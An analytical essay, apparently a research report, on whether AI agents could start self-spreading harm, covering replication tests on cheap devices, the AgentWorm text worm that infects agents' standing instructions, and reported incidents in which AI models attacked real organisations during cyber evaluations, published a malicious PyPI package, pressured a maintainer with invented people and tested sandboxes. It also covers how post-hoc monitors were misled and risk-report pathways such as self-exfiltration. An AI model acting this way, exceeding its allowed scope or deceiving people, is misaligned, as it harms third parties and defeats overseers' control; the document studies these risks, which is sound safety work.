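Zhou and Freeman tested replication on eight simulated Android devices, each left with one entry point that required no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, got a model running on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 was therefore not copying itself. None of the other open-weight models tested completed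 the sequence without GLM-5.2 in charge.

GLM-5.2, the model that could manage replication, was far too big to run on the devices. Its weights take up more than a terabyte. A TV box like those in the test has 4 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill the memory of more than 250 such boxes. Models small enough to run on these devices couldn't manage replication reliably.

A single cheap device can run only a very limited model. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test of a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

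#### Will the gap close?

Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They base this forecast on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Skill at replication could improve faster or slower than general ability.

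Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the Gemma model, at the speeds they ran on the TV boxes. A more capable model of the same size would run no faster on those boxes, though it might make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices, the peak size of a real network of hijacked consumer devices called Kimwolf, would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, even at the fastest of these speeds. Copies can work at the same time, so the elapsed time could be much shorter. If each copy of the Gemma model ran on a group of 15 devices, two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies, and growing from one copy to that many takes 17 doublings. If each group could set up another in 71 to 150 hours, with no failures or interference, that would take between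 seven weeks and three and a half months.

Whether doubling every few days is too slow for a worm depends on how soon anyone would respond. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic chose these devices because they tend to be poorly secured. Few people check their TV box for infection, and its maker may never update it. A well-run company would very likely stop a worm that spreads this slowly, but the worm might last a long time on home devices.

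It is less clear how much harm it could do there. Anthropic estimates that two million boxes would together have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Replacing every box at $55 would cost $110 million, roughly a tenth of California's $1 billion threshold. To cause a catastrophe, the boxes would have to attack something more important.

Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as calling their results an upper bound because of the missing password, and as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

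### Spread by message

If every target already has a model, a worm doesn't have to carry one. OpenClaw is free software for running a personal AI agent that stays on all day, reads group chats, runs commands and answers messages. It had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. The agent keeps its standing instructions in ordinary text files and rereads them whenever it starts.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) built a worm made of text and tested it on OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. An agent that accepts the text adds it to its own standing instructions. It then follows the worm's instructions after every restart and passes them to other agents it meets.

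The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five language models, three routes of infection and three harmful payloads. On average, 63% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 82% when the worm spread through add-ons that users share, a route that worked against every model tested. An adapted version of the worm did about as well against Hermes Agent, which a different group developed, so the weakness isn't limited to OpenClaw.

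The infection passed along chains of up to five agents. It weakened mainly because language models tend to reword what they repeat, and after enough rewording the text no longer worked. Rewording slows the worm only on the route where models have to repeat the text themselves. Fixed code doesn't have this limit because it copies itself exactly.

R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, depends as much on how many agents it passes the text to as on how often the text infects them. A 63% success rate is therefore not enough to tell whether the spread can sustain itself. If every infected agent passed the text to exactly one other, only about 10% of chains would get through five steps, since 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10. If every infected agent passed it to two others, R would be 1.26 and the infection could grow.

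#### The worm's "R0"

Zhang and colleagues also report a figure they call R0, the usual symbol for R at the start of an outbreak. They count the new infections an infected agent causes in one cycle of the worm's activity, whereas R includes all the new infections the agent causes before it recovers or stops.

Suppose that an infected agent infects 0.3 others per cycle and stays infected for ten cycles. Its R, the total number of agents it infects, is 3, which is above the threshold of 1 even though the per-cycle figure is below it. AgentWorm's text stays in an agent's instructions until somebody removes it, so its R could be much higher than its per-cycle figure. The published figure measures only the rate of infection per cycle and can't be compared with the R of Slammer or of a disease.

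The projection for a larger population assumes uniform mixing, meaning that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. In practice, agents meet in particular chats and forums. The projection could overestimate the spread, because an infection inside one small group soon runs into agents that already have it, which slows growth. It could also underestimate the spread, because an agent that belongs to hundreds of groups could carry the infection between them.

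The number of vulnerable agents is also small compared with the number of computers that earlier worms could infect. If AgentWorm reached all 40,000 OpenClaw instances, and restoring each one cost about $6,000, as it did for each of Maersk's computers after NotPetya, the total would be $240 million. But an agent often has access to its owner's accounts and messages, so it could do more damage than a wiped laptop, and the number of such agents is growing quickly.

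OpenClaw's own sandbox, a setting that limits what an agent can reach and change, stopped the worm completely. But Zhang and colleagues examined configurations that users had made public and found no deployment with the critical controls switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical. Still, WannaCry also spread because many people had not used an available protection.

### Would it work against real defences?

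Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compares the environments in such tests to "soft jelly". He says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that Palisade's results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, says we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. They may both be right, since O'Reilly is talking about present networks and Ladish about where the trend leads.

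#### Patched and divided networks

O'Reilly's objection also applies to Guan and colleagues' test. Every machine on their network was vulnerable, and any machine could contact any other. They describe this as a worst case. Many companies use firewalls to segment their networks into groups of machines that can barely communicate with other groups. A worm might then infect one group and go no further, just as NotPetya spread widely within companies but seldom crossed between unconnected ones. Guan and colleagues agree that isolation would slow an AI worm, and they recommend more of it.

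They are less optimistic about patching. It stops a traditional worm by fixing the particular flaws the worm needs, but an AI worm can look for whatever weakness a machine has.

For instance, suppose there are ten common weaknesses, each affecting 3% of machines independently. A worm that can exploit only one of them can infect 3% of machines, and patching that weakness everywhere reduces that share to zero. A worm that can exploit any of the ten can infect about 26% of machines, because 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26. Patching one weakness everywhere only reduces this to about 24%.

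This is a real advantage, but the share of machines an AI worm could actually enter matters a great deal. Because every machine in the test had a planted weakness, the experiment doesn't show whether that share would be 26% or 2% on an ordinary company's network. Many of the weaknesses were also setup mistakes, such as unchanged default passwords, which a careful administrator can correct but no software company can patch.

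Guan and colleagues also argue that the time available for patching is shrinking. WannaCry and NotPetya found many machines that still lacked a patch released months earlier. An AI worm that can exploit a weakness within days of its publication would find far more machines unpatched.

#### Visible traffic

At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes, more than ten million times the size of the Slammer worm. Tom's Hardware argues that sending such files from machine to machine, and then keeping the parts of a divided model in contact, would produce so much traffic that defenders would easily notice it.

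Anthropic's researchers reply that the weights need not come from an infected machine. A new host could download them from a public library of models, and many captured devices would need no weights at all. These downloads would be less conspicuous because many people download models for ordinary reasons, though a television box doing so would still look odd to anyone who checked. Someone could also block the downloads at the library, at least until the worm found another source.

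Guan and colleagues gave their worm no means of hiding and no instructions to hide, so that their work would be less useful to criminals. The worm left plenty of traces, but these are poor evidence of whether defenders would catch a malicious version. Nobody has tested a malicious version against a competent security team.

A company that hosts a model can refuse harmful requests or close an account, but it can't do either when a worm runs a downloaded open-weight model on stolen hardware. Worms that spread through messages are more vulnerable to such defences, because many personal agents depend on hosted models, and the companies hosting them could learn to recognise and block the worm's text.

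### What keeps going when the first agent stops?

The experiments differ in whether the spread would survive the end of the run that began it.

| Experiment | What carries out each further step | If the first agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Copies of the agent on captured machines | Spread continues if a copy has captured a suitable GPU |
| Palisade Research | Copies of the agent on captured machines | Spread continues |
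| Zhou and Freeman, simulated devices | GLM-5.2 on an outside server | Spread stops when that server does |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each victim's own agent, following the text | Spread continues |

All of this is agent-driven spread, because an AI model takes part in every step. In Zhou and Freeman's test, though, one model on one server did all the difficult work. The eight small models it installed could not have continued spreading without it, so switching off that server would have ended the spread.

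Guan and colleagues' worm would survive the loss of its first machine. But every copy has the same instruction to break into more machines and keeps following it in each new setting. A defender of the consistency premise could reasonably say that the copies together show the persistent pursuit of a harmful goal that the premise describes.

AgentWorm fits the premise less well. The infected agents still work for their owners, and none of them needs to have the goal of spreading the worm or even recognise it as a worm. Each follows an instruction that it found among its own instructions. The worm's text also contains no plan for what to do when a sandbox blocks it. The worm relies on an AI's reasoning at every step of its spread, but its weaknesses are much more like those of fixed code. It is probably the best experimental example of AI agents spreading harm without any agent steadily pursuing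 it, although someone had to write the worm's text.

None of these experiments tested passive spread, in which an agent would write a fixed program, release it and stop. Researchers already know from ordinary worms how such a program behaves after release, but not whether an agent could write one that works, or whether it would. The experiments provide some evidence that an agent could, because breaking into unfamiliar machines and starting software on them takes many of the same skills. Tom's Hardware mentions a hybrid that uses conventional code for routine work and calls on a model only when something unexpected happens. Such a worm would have some of the speed of passive spread and some of the adaptability of an agent, and would produce less traffic.

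### Ability and inclination

Most of these experiments give evidence about whether agents can spread when someone tells them to, but not about whether they would do so without being told. The Fudan researchers told their models to replicate, Guan and colleagues designed their agent as a worm, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the text that infected theirs.

An agent's ability to spread matters on its own if a malicious person gives the instructions. A developer who wants to know whether an ordinary job could go badly wrong also needs evidence about whether the agent is inclined to spread.

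Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments of this kind. In each trial, three copies of the same model had four hours to translate a program from Python into another language. The researchers gave each agent a different target language and did not mention the other two agents. All three were working on the same program on the same machine, so each kept finding that something had undone its work.

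With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, though nobody had told them to attack anything or to spread. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

Anthropic describes the sabotage as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". It ran 120 trials with each model but does not say in how many of them the malware replicated itself, and its examples do not include code that copied itself to a new machine. A script that keeps restarting and stopping other programs can do harm for as long as the machine is on, but it stays on that machine, so its R is zero. The study is therefore good evidence that agents will sabotage one another when ordinary instructions conflict, but much weaker evidence that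 they will release something that spreads.

The trials' outcomes differed greatly between models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, often after the agents explained the misunderstanding and removed their malicious code. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended with one agent locking out the others, or did not end at all. Greater ability didn't reliably lead to restraint, since some Mythos agents locked out their rivals and only later undid the lockouts.

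These agents had no lasting harmful goal. They were trying to finish a translation, and several sent one another apologies afterwards. But they removed their scripts only later in the same run, so an agent that reached its time limit first would have left its script running with nobody to stop it.

Another experiment in the same study produced something closer to a cascade. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents all began checking for a free place, up to 30 times a second, and their checks clogged the system. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent's behaviour was harmless enough by itself, and nothing copied itself. The AWS failure of October 2025 grew in a similar way.

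Models may recognise laboratory tests of their inclinations as tests, which makes the results less reliable. While assessing real incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems, Anthropic simulated the circumstances and tested two other models in them. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but at rates that Anthropic found concerning. In every case, the model first stated, correctly, that its environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for live systems. The models might have behaved better if they had believed the targets were real, but this is only partly reassuring, because an agent that mistakes a live system for a simulation will do real damage.

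## Observed incidents: agent runs on live systems and worms in package registries

During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software, while mistakenly describing the registry as simulated in its written reasoning. The package ran on 15 real systems in less than an hour.

### How the package reached PyPI

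The evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a computer to find hidden information called the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises for Anthropic, had invented a company for the model to attack. The prompt stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look, but a configuration error had left the internet open. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), Anthropic has not disclosed the date of the run, only that the incidents it reported in July went back as far as April.

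Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a weakness that Mythos 5 found in the exercise's fictional company. A document told the company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, so if Mythos 5 published a package under that name, the company's machines would install it. Anthropic doesn't know whether the exercise's designers intended this solution.

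In September, Anthropic published the transcript and a timeline of the run's 1,881 actions:

| Actions | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet with credentials it found in the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers, because a PyPI account needs an email address |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number to register an email address, and briefly for money to pay for one |
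| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials and used them on a real company |
| 1685–1881 | Worked on another malicious package until the session timed out |

About 70% of the run came between the decision to publish and the publication, and much of that time was spent on sign-up checks meant to keep out automated programs. Inc. Russia reports that the model's attempts to solve picture puzzles take up about 150 of the transcript's 1,022 pages, far more than its work on the attack itself. The checks delayed Mythos 5 for hours, but it eventually registered with a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

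### Fifteen systems and no known onward spread

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages on isolated machines to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

Publishing the package was fan-out. Mythos 5 had not chosen the 15 systems and did not yet know of the company whose database it later entered. Neither of Anthropic's reports mentions that the infection spread from those systems to others or that the package could copy itself, so R was zero as far as anyone has reported.

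The agent carried out the database intrusion itself, so that wasn't onward spread either. The package sent the credentials to a collection point, where Mythos 5 read them and then used them. If the run had ended just after publication, the package would still have run on the scanners, but the credentials would have gone unused unless someone else had found them. The harm that could continue without the agent lasted less than an hour.

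The package reached only fifteen machines, largely because almost no machines except scanners had a reason to install an unknown package. A malicious version of a popular package would reach far more machines, including those of programmers who publish their own packages.

### The npm worms

In September 2025, a self-copying worm called Shai-Hulud began to infect packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to other packages that the programmer maintained and published the new versions. Anyone who installed one of those could then infect more packages. The worm was fixed code that spread passively and did not need an AI agent.

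Every copy of Shai-Hulud had to pass through npm to reach new victims, so GitHub, which owns npm, could block the worm's route for everyone. It removed more than 500 infected packages and had the registry reject uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Defenders had no such option against Slammer, because its copies went directly from machine to machine.

The block worked only against code that GitHub could recognise. In November 2025, a changed version infected nearly 800 packages within a few days. It posted stolen secrets in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories (online project folders). At one point, the security company Wiz saw about 1,000 new repositories every half hour. On some machines where the worm could neither steal secrets nor spread, it tried to delete the user's files. GitHub had already announced that it would cancel npm's older, long-lived publishing keys on 9 December,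 but the outbreak came about two weeks earlier.

The worms did little direct damage compared with NotPetya, which also entered through software updates. Still, stolen keys can be used to cause harm long afterwards. Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, blamed the November worm for exposing keys that thieves used in December to steal about $8.5 million from its users. That loss is less than 1% of California's $1 billion threshold.

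#### How quickly must a registry react?

For a worm like this, we can count infected packages as the cases. The reproduction number is then roughly

R = installations before removal × share of installations that expose a publishing key × packages infected per key.

Suppose programmers download a package 2 million times a week, or about 12,000 times an hour. If one download in 10,000 exposes a key, and each key lets the worm infect five more equally popular packages, R is about 6 when the registry removes each package after an hour. Removing each package after ten minutes lowers R to about 1. These numbers are illustrative. Most packages are far less popular, so most infected packages would cause no further cases, while a few would cause many.

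The same formula explains why the Mythos 5 package did not spread. If the only machines that install a package are scanners with no publishing keys, R is zero even if the registry takes a week to remove it. PyPI removed the package in under an hour, which was fast enough for an obscure package but might be too slow for a self-copying version of a popular one.

The incident gives little evidence about whether Mythos 5 would release such a worm. Its plan only required one company's machines to install one package, so copying the package elsewhere would not have helped. An agent might have a reason to write code that spreads if it had to get through several organisations' systems to reach the flag.

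### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

Anthropic changed its mind about why the incident happened. In July, it judged this and two similar incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure in the models. The models had been wrong about their situation, arguably with good reason, because the prompt had ruled out internet access and such exercises often use realistic targets.

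By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to finish the task even when this could do harm.

Mythos 5 noticed early on that PyPI's sign-up page looked like the real internet. It wrote that, if so, publishing there would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but immediately decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because it took the year shown on the systems, 2026, as a sign of staging. It never properly tested whether it was in a simulation. When scanners installed the package, it assumed that they were scripted characters in the exercise.

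Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of them likely to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet, although it could evidently recognise the evidence when asked.

Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the decision to publish, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then wrote that its target might be real more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise just as often, in about 45% of replays. It gave up publishing on PyPI only when the output included an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

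Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder restricting it to the systems named in its task came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this decline a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

These replays begin with a history of actions that the model has already taken, and the added evidence may look artificial, so the percentages are rough. They still make an honest mistake look like an inadequate explanation. (Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity, but considers those results inconclusive.)

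Anthropic found no aim beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide evidence. Mythos 5 was trying to find the flag and would have had no further use for PyPI after finding it. The incident is therefore good evidence that a run can be harmful without a lasting goal, which is the first step of the argument against the consistency premise.

#### A flaw that every copy shares

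The recklessness was more than a one-off accident, and was probably caused partly by training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the version trained without these tasks because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake.

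Later tests support that view. On a scale for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version trained with more tasks of this general kind averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic still does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in this model.

All instances of a model share the same training, so a situation that makes one act recklessly will probably do the same to many others. Hägele and colleagues' measure would count these repeated failures as bias rather than variance. But a model can fail consistently in one kind of situation without pursuing any harmful goal across situations.

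### Three more incidents

Anthropic found three other incidents in exercises from the same partner. It discovered one of them, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, only in August.

| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What the model did to real systems | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | It could not find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name | Downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
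| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | The model recognised a real company |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | Took administrator access to an outside machine | It used up its budget for text |

The Mythos 5 run brings the total to seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. All fit the definition of a bounded run, and a single instance worked alone in each. Stolen data and a deleted account are lasting harms, but they don't spread.

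Two of the models would probably have stopped if they had been able to. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after breaking its target, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working way to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

The internal model left the real company alone in the original run, but in replays from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Its original decision is therefore less reassuring than it seemed in July, when Anthropic presented it as a sign that newer models might behave better.

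How worrying that is depends on whether its decisions are independent. If each stretch of ten actions had a separate 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%,

and within 500 actions it would be about 94%. If a model that carries on once is also more likely to carry on the next time, the attack could continue until the run hits some outside limit. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

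### How often do such runs happen?

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, the model attacked real organisations. After discovering that it had missed some transcripts, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from a wider pool. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

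That rate was low partly because the conditions rarely occurred together. The models had been told to attack something, could reach the internet, and had none of the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products. In most cases, they also could not finish the task properly. When Anthropic simulated these conditions, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

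These percentages probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester adjusted each scenario to bring out bad behaviour, and the models that misbehaved correctly believed the scenario was at least partly fake. The difference between models is more informative than the exact rates and suggests that training can greatly reduce the problem.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. Its own tests on ordinary programming tasks are some evidence against this. When the only way to finish was to test or break the limits of a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Leaving a sandbox is much less serious than publishing malware, but both show a disregard for limits, and the models in these tests showed it without being told to attack anything.

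As a rough illustration, suppose that one run in 100,000 meets conditions like these and that a model then does something severely harmful 30% of the time. A million runs a day would include three harmful ones. In nearly all of them, the harm would presumably stop when the run ended. As far as anyone knows, it did in all seven of Anthropic's runs.

### The UK tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in tests it ran from 25 to 28 July 2026, whereas Anthropic's incidents stemmed from a configuration error. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that these came from ten runs, most by Mythos 5 and the rest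 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

Mythos 5 acted outside the challenge in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it failed to break into the simulated network and turned to a real software project on GitHub. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to the project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

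If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the next version. That would have been fan-out again, but through a project with actual users. Mythos 5 only had to get past automated sign-up checks on PyPI, whereas here it needed a person's approval and tried to get it by deception.

In the PyPI replays, the model abandoned its original plan when told unambiguously that the systems were real. But in AISI's tests, Mythos 5 often continued even after repeated messages that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and it often acknowledged that it might do harm. Telling the model that its target is real may therefore be enough to stop it in some settings but not in others.

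When this run was replayed from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in only 21% of full runs, probably because each replay starts when the model has already made considerable progress toward the attack, while a full run starts from the beginning.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

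The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, involved far more agents. Several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the platform's live systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

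A plan passed between agents can outlast the run that produced it. An agent might post a method and stop, and others might read it hours later and improve on it. This is much closer to agent-driven spread than anything in Anthropic's incidents. But the agents were working on the same evaluation, and METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how it was scored. Because hundreds of agents shared an aim, even a narrow and probably short-lived one, this is a poor counterexample to the consistency premise.

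Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of the eight regular models it tested attacked the simulated platform. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its training tasks, and that version attacked the platform in 38% of runs. The simulation's weaknesses were easy to exploit, so it measured the models' willingness to attack more than their skill. The results suggest that habits learned from badly designed training tasks can make such attacks more likely.

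### Who noticed, and when?

PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package in under an hour, but Anthropic took much longer to find out what had happened. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and identified its first three incidents the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and came to light in August. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

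Defenders can stop a worm without knowing who released it, so how far it spreads depends more on how quickly the registry responds than on how quickly the developer does. But if the developer is slow, other copies of the same model keep running in the same faulty conditions, as happened with the four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked one company.

Monitoring might have caught most of the incidents. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three incidents Anthropic tested, but Anthropic had switched them off because they would also have blocked the exercises. Another system, a language model that reviews records of agents' work afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because it relied on the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid Mythos 5's reasoning and left only its actions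 and their results, the reviewer flagged about 50%.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes Anthropic made after the incidents, including monitors that halt a test or training run when a model tests its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Halting a run does not remove a package that is already on a registry, so a monitor has to act before publication. Anthropic also started testing models before release for a tendency to publish harmful content to package registries. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a section on this tendency.

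Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR's later publications on Anthropic address other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied solely on the company's August risk report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's 5 November report, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, is also separate from the investigation. The detailed explanation of the PyPI incident therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic, which trained the model, although anyone can check it against the published transcript.

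## Expert assessments: what risk reports assume about single runs

In a risk report, an AI developer estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and explains its reasoning. Anthropic's reports are directly relevant to the consistency premise because they discuss how many harmful acts each route to catastrophe would take.

### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first such report, written as practice and based mainly on Claude Opus 4. It concludes that there is a very low but not fully negligible risk of "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

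The conclusion rested partly on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. Anthropic (2025) added that the model might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts, and found the lack of "consistent, coherent dangerous goals" significantly reassuring but not sufficient. The evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that requires long, reliable and hidden work, but "less reassurance" about harm from one-off actions.

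In the pilot, Anthropic examined nine pathways to catastrophe and was least able to rule out a model leaking confidential information to damage its developer. A leak may take only one act, and nobody can take the information back once others have copied it. Anthropic also considered this pathway the furthest from direct catastrophic harm and left it out of its later lists.

### How many harmful acts does each pathway need?

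The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), focused on Claude Opus 4.6. It separates coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues a dangerous goal across a wide range of ordinary uses, from context-dependent misalignment, in which the goal appears only in a few situations. Anthropic thought coherent misalignment very unlikely. It was less sure about the context-dependent kind and acknowledged that its tests might have missed rare forms.

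The table lists the report's eight pathways. The last column is Anthropic's rating of how much the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals reduces the risk.

| Pathway | Number of harmful acts | Difficulty | Reassurance from lack of dangerous goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing safety research slightly badly | High | Low | Strong |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low | High | Moderate |
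| Leaving weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Copying itself to an outside server and operating there | Low | High | Moderate |
| Running an unauthorised copy inside the company | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
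| Undermining decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong |

Anthropic argues that a model would need consistent dangerous goals to commit many harmful acts in unrelated settings, and its tests found no sign of such goals. This is less reassuring for pathways to harm that need only a few acts. For those, Anthropic's report relies more on the argument that each pathway requires something Opus 4.6 would probably fail at or get caught doing.

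No pathway in the table is clearly both easy and achievable in a few acts, but an accidental release could be. In Watts's model of cascades, a single random failure occasionally brought down a whole network. Anthropic writes that the less a pathway depends on frequent or complex acts, the more it needs an analysis of its own safeguards, and by that reasoning self-propagating accidents need one too.

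The report comes closest to discussing a single run when it considers a model that comes across text that makes it misaligned. Anthropic thinks such a model would be very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within a single context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once. A long run can fill several context windows. The model would have to spread its aims to other instances, and people would probably notice in time, because most pathways "likely take at least a few days to become irreversible".

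A few days is a sensible estimate of the time needed to corrupt a research programme, but it is far too long for a fast worm. Slammer infected nearly all its targets in ten minutes, and NotPetya did most of its damage to Maersk within about two hours. Guan and colleagues' AI worm was slower and fits the estimate much better, taking about five days to reach half of a small network.

The report also sets a high threshold for catastrophe, at the level of existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses the thresholds in California's law in separate documents. A worm that caused $10 billion in damage might therefore not count as a catastrophe in the report.

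### Why the rating rose

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but the company chose the higher one because it had become less certain. The incidents lowered Anthropic's confidence in its evidence but left its list of eight pathways to catastrophe essentially unchanged.

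The August report breaks risk down into three factors:

risk = chance of harmful behaviour × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Self-propagating effects matter most for the second factor. Suppose an agent's typical mistake costs $1,000, but one mistake in 10,000 starts a worm that costs $10 billion. Such worms add $1 million to the average cost of a mistake, a thousand times the typical cost. As with blackouts, an average taken from a short record would probably be far too low.

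The August report may not cover such a mistake. According to thezvi, its threat model excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, and its main list of threats leaves out cyberattacks. The February report had listed "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of sabotage. Recklessness like that of Mythos 5 could still count as misalignment under the August definition, but simply misunderstanding a command would not.

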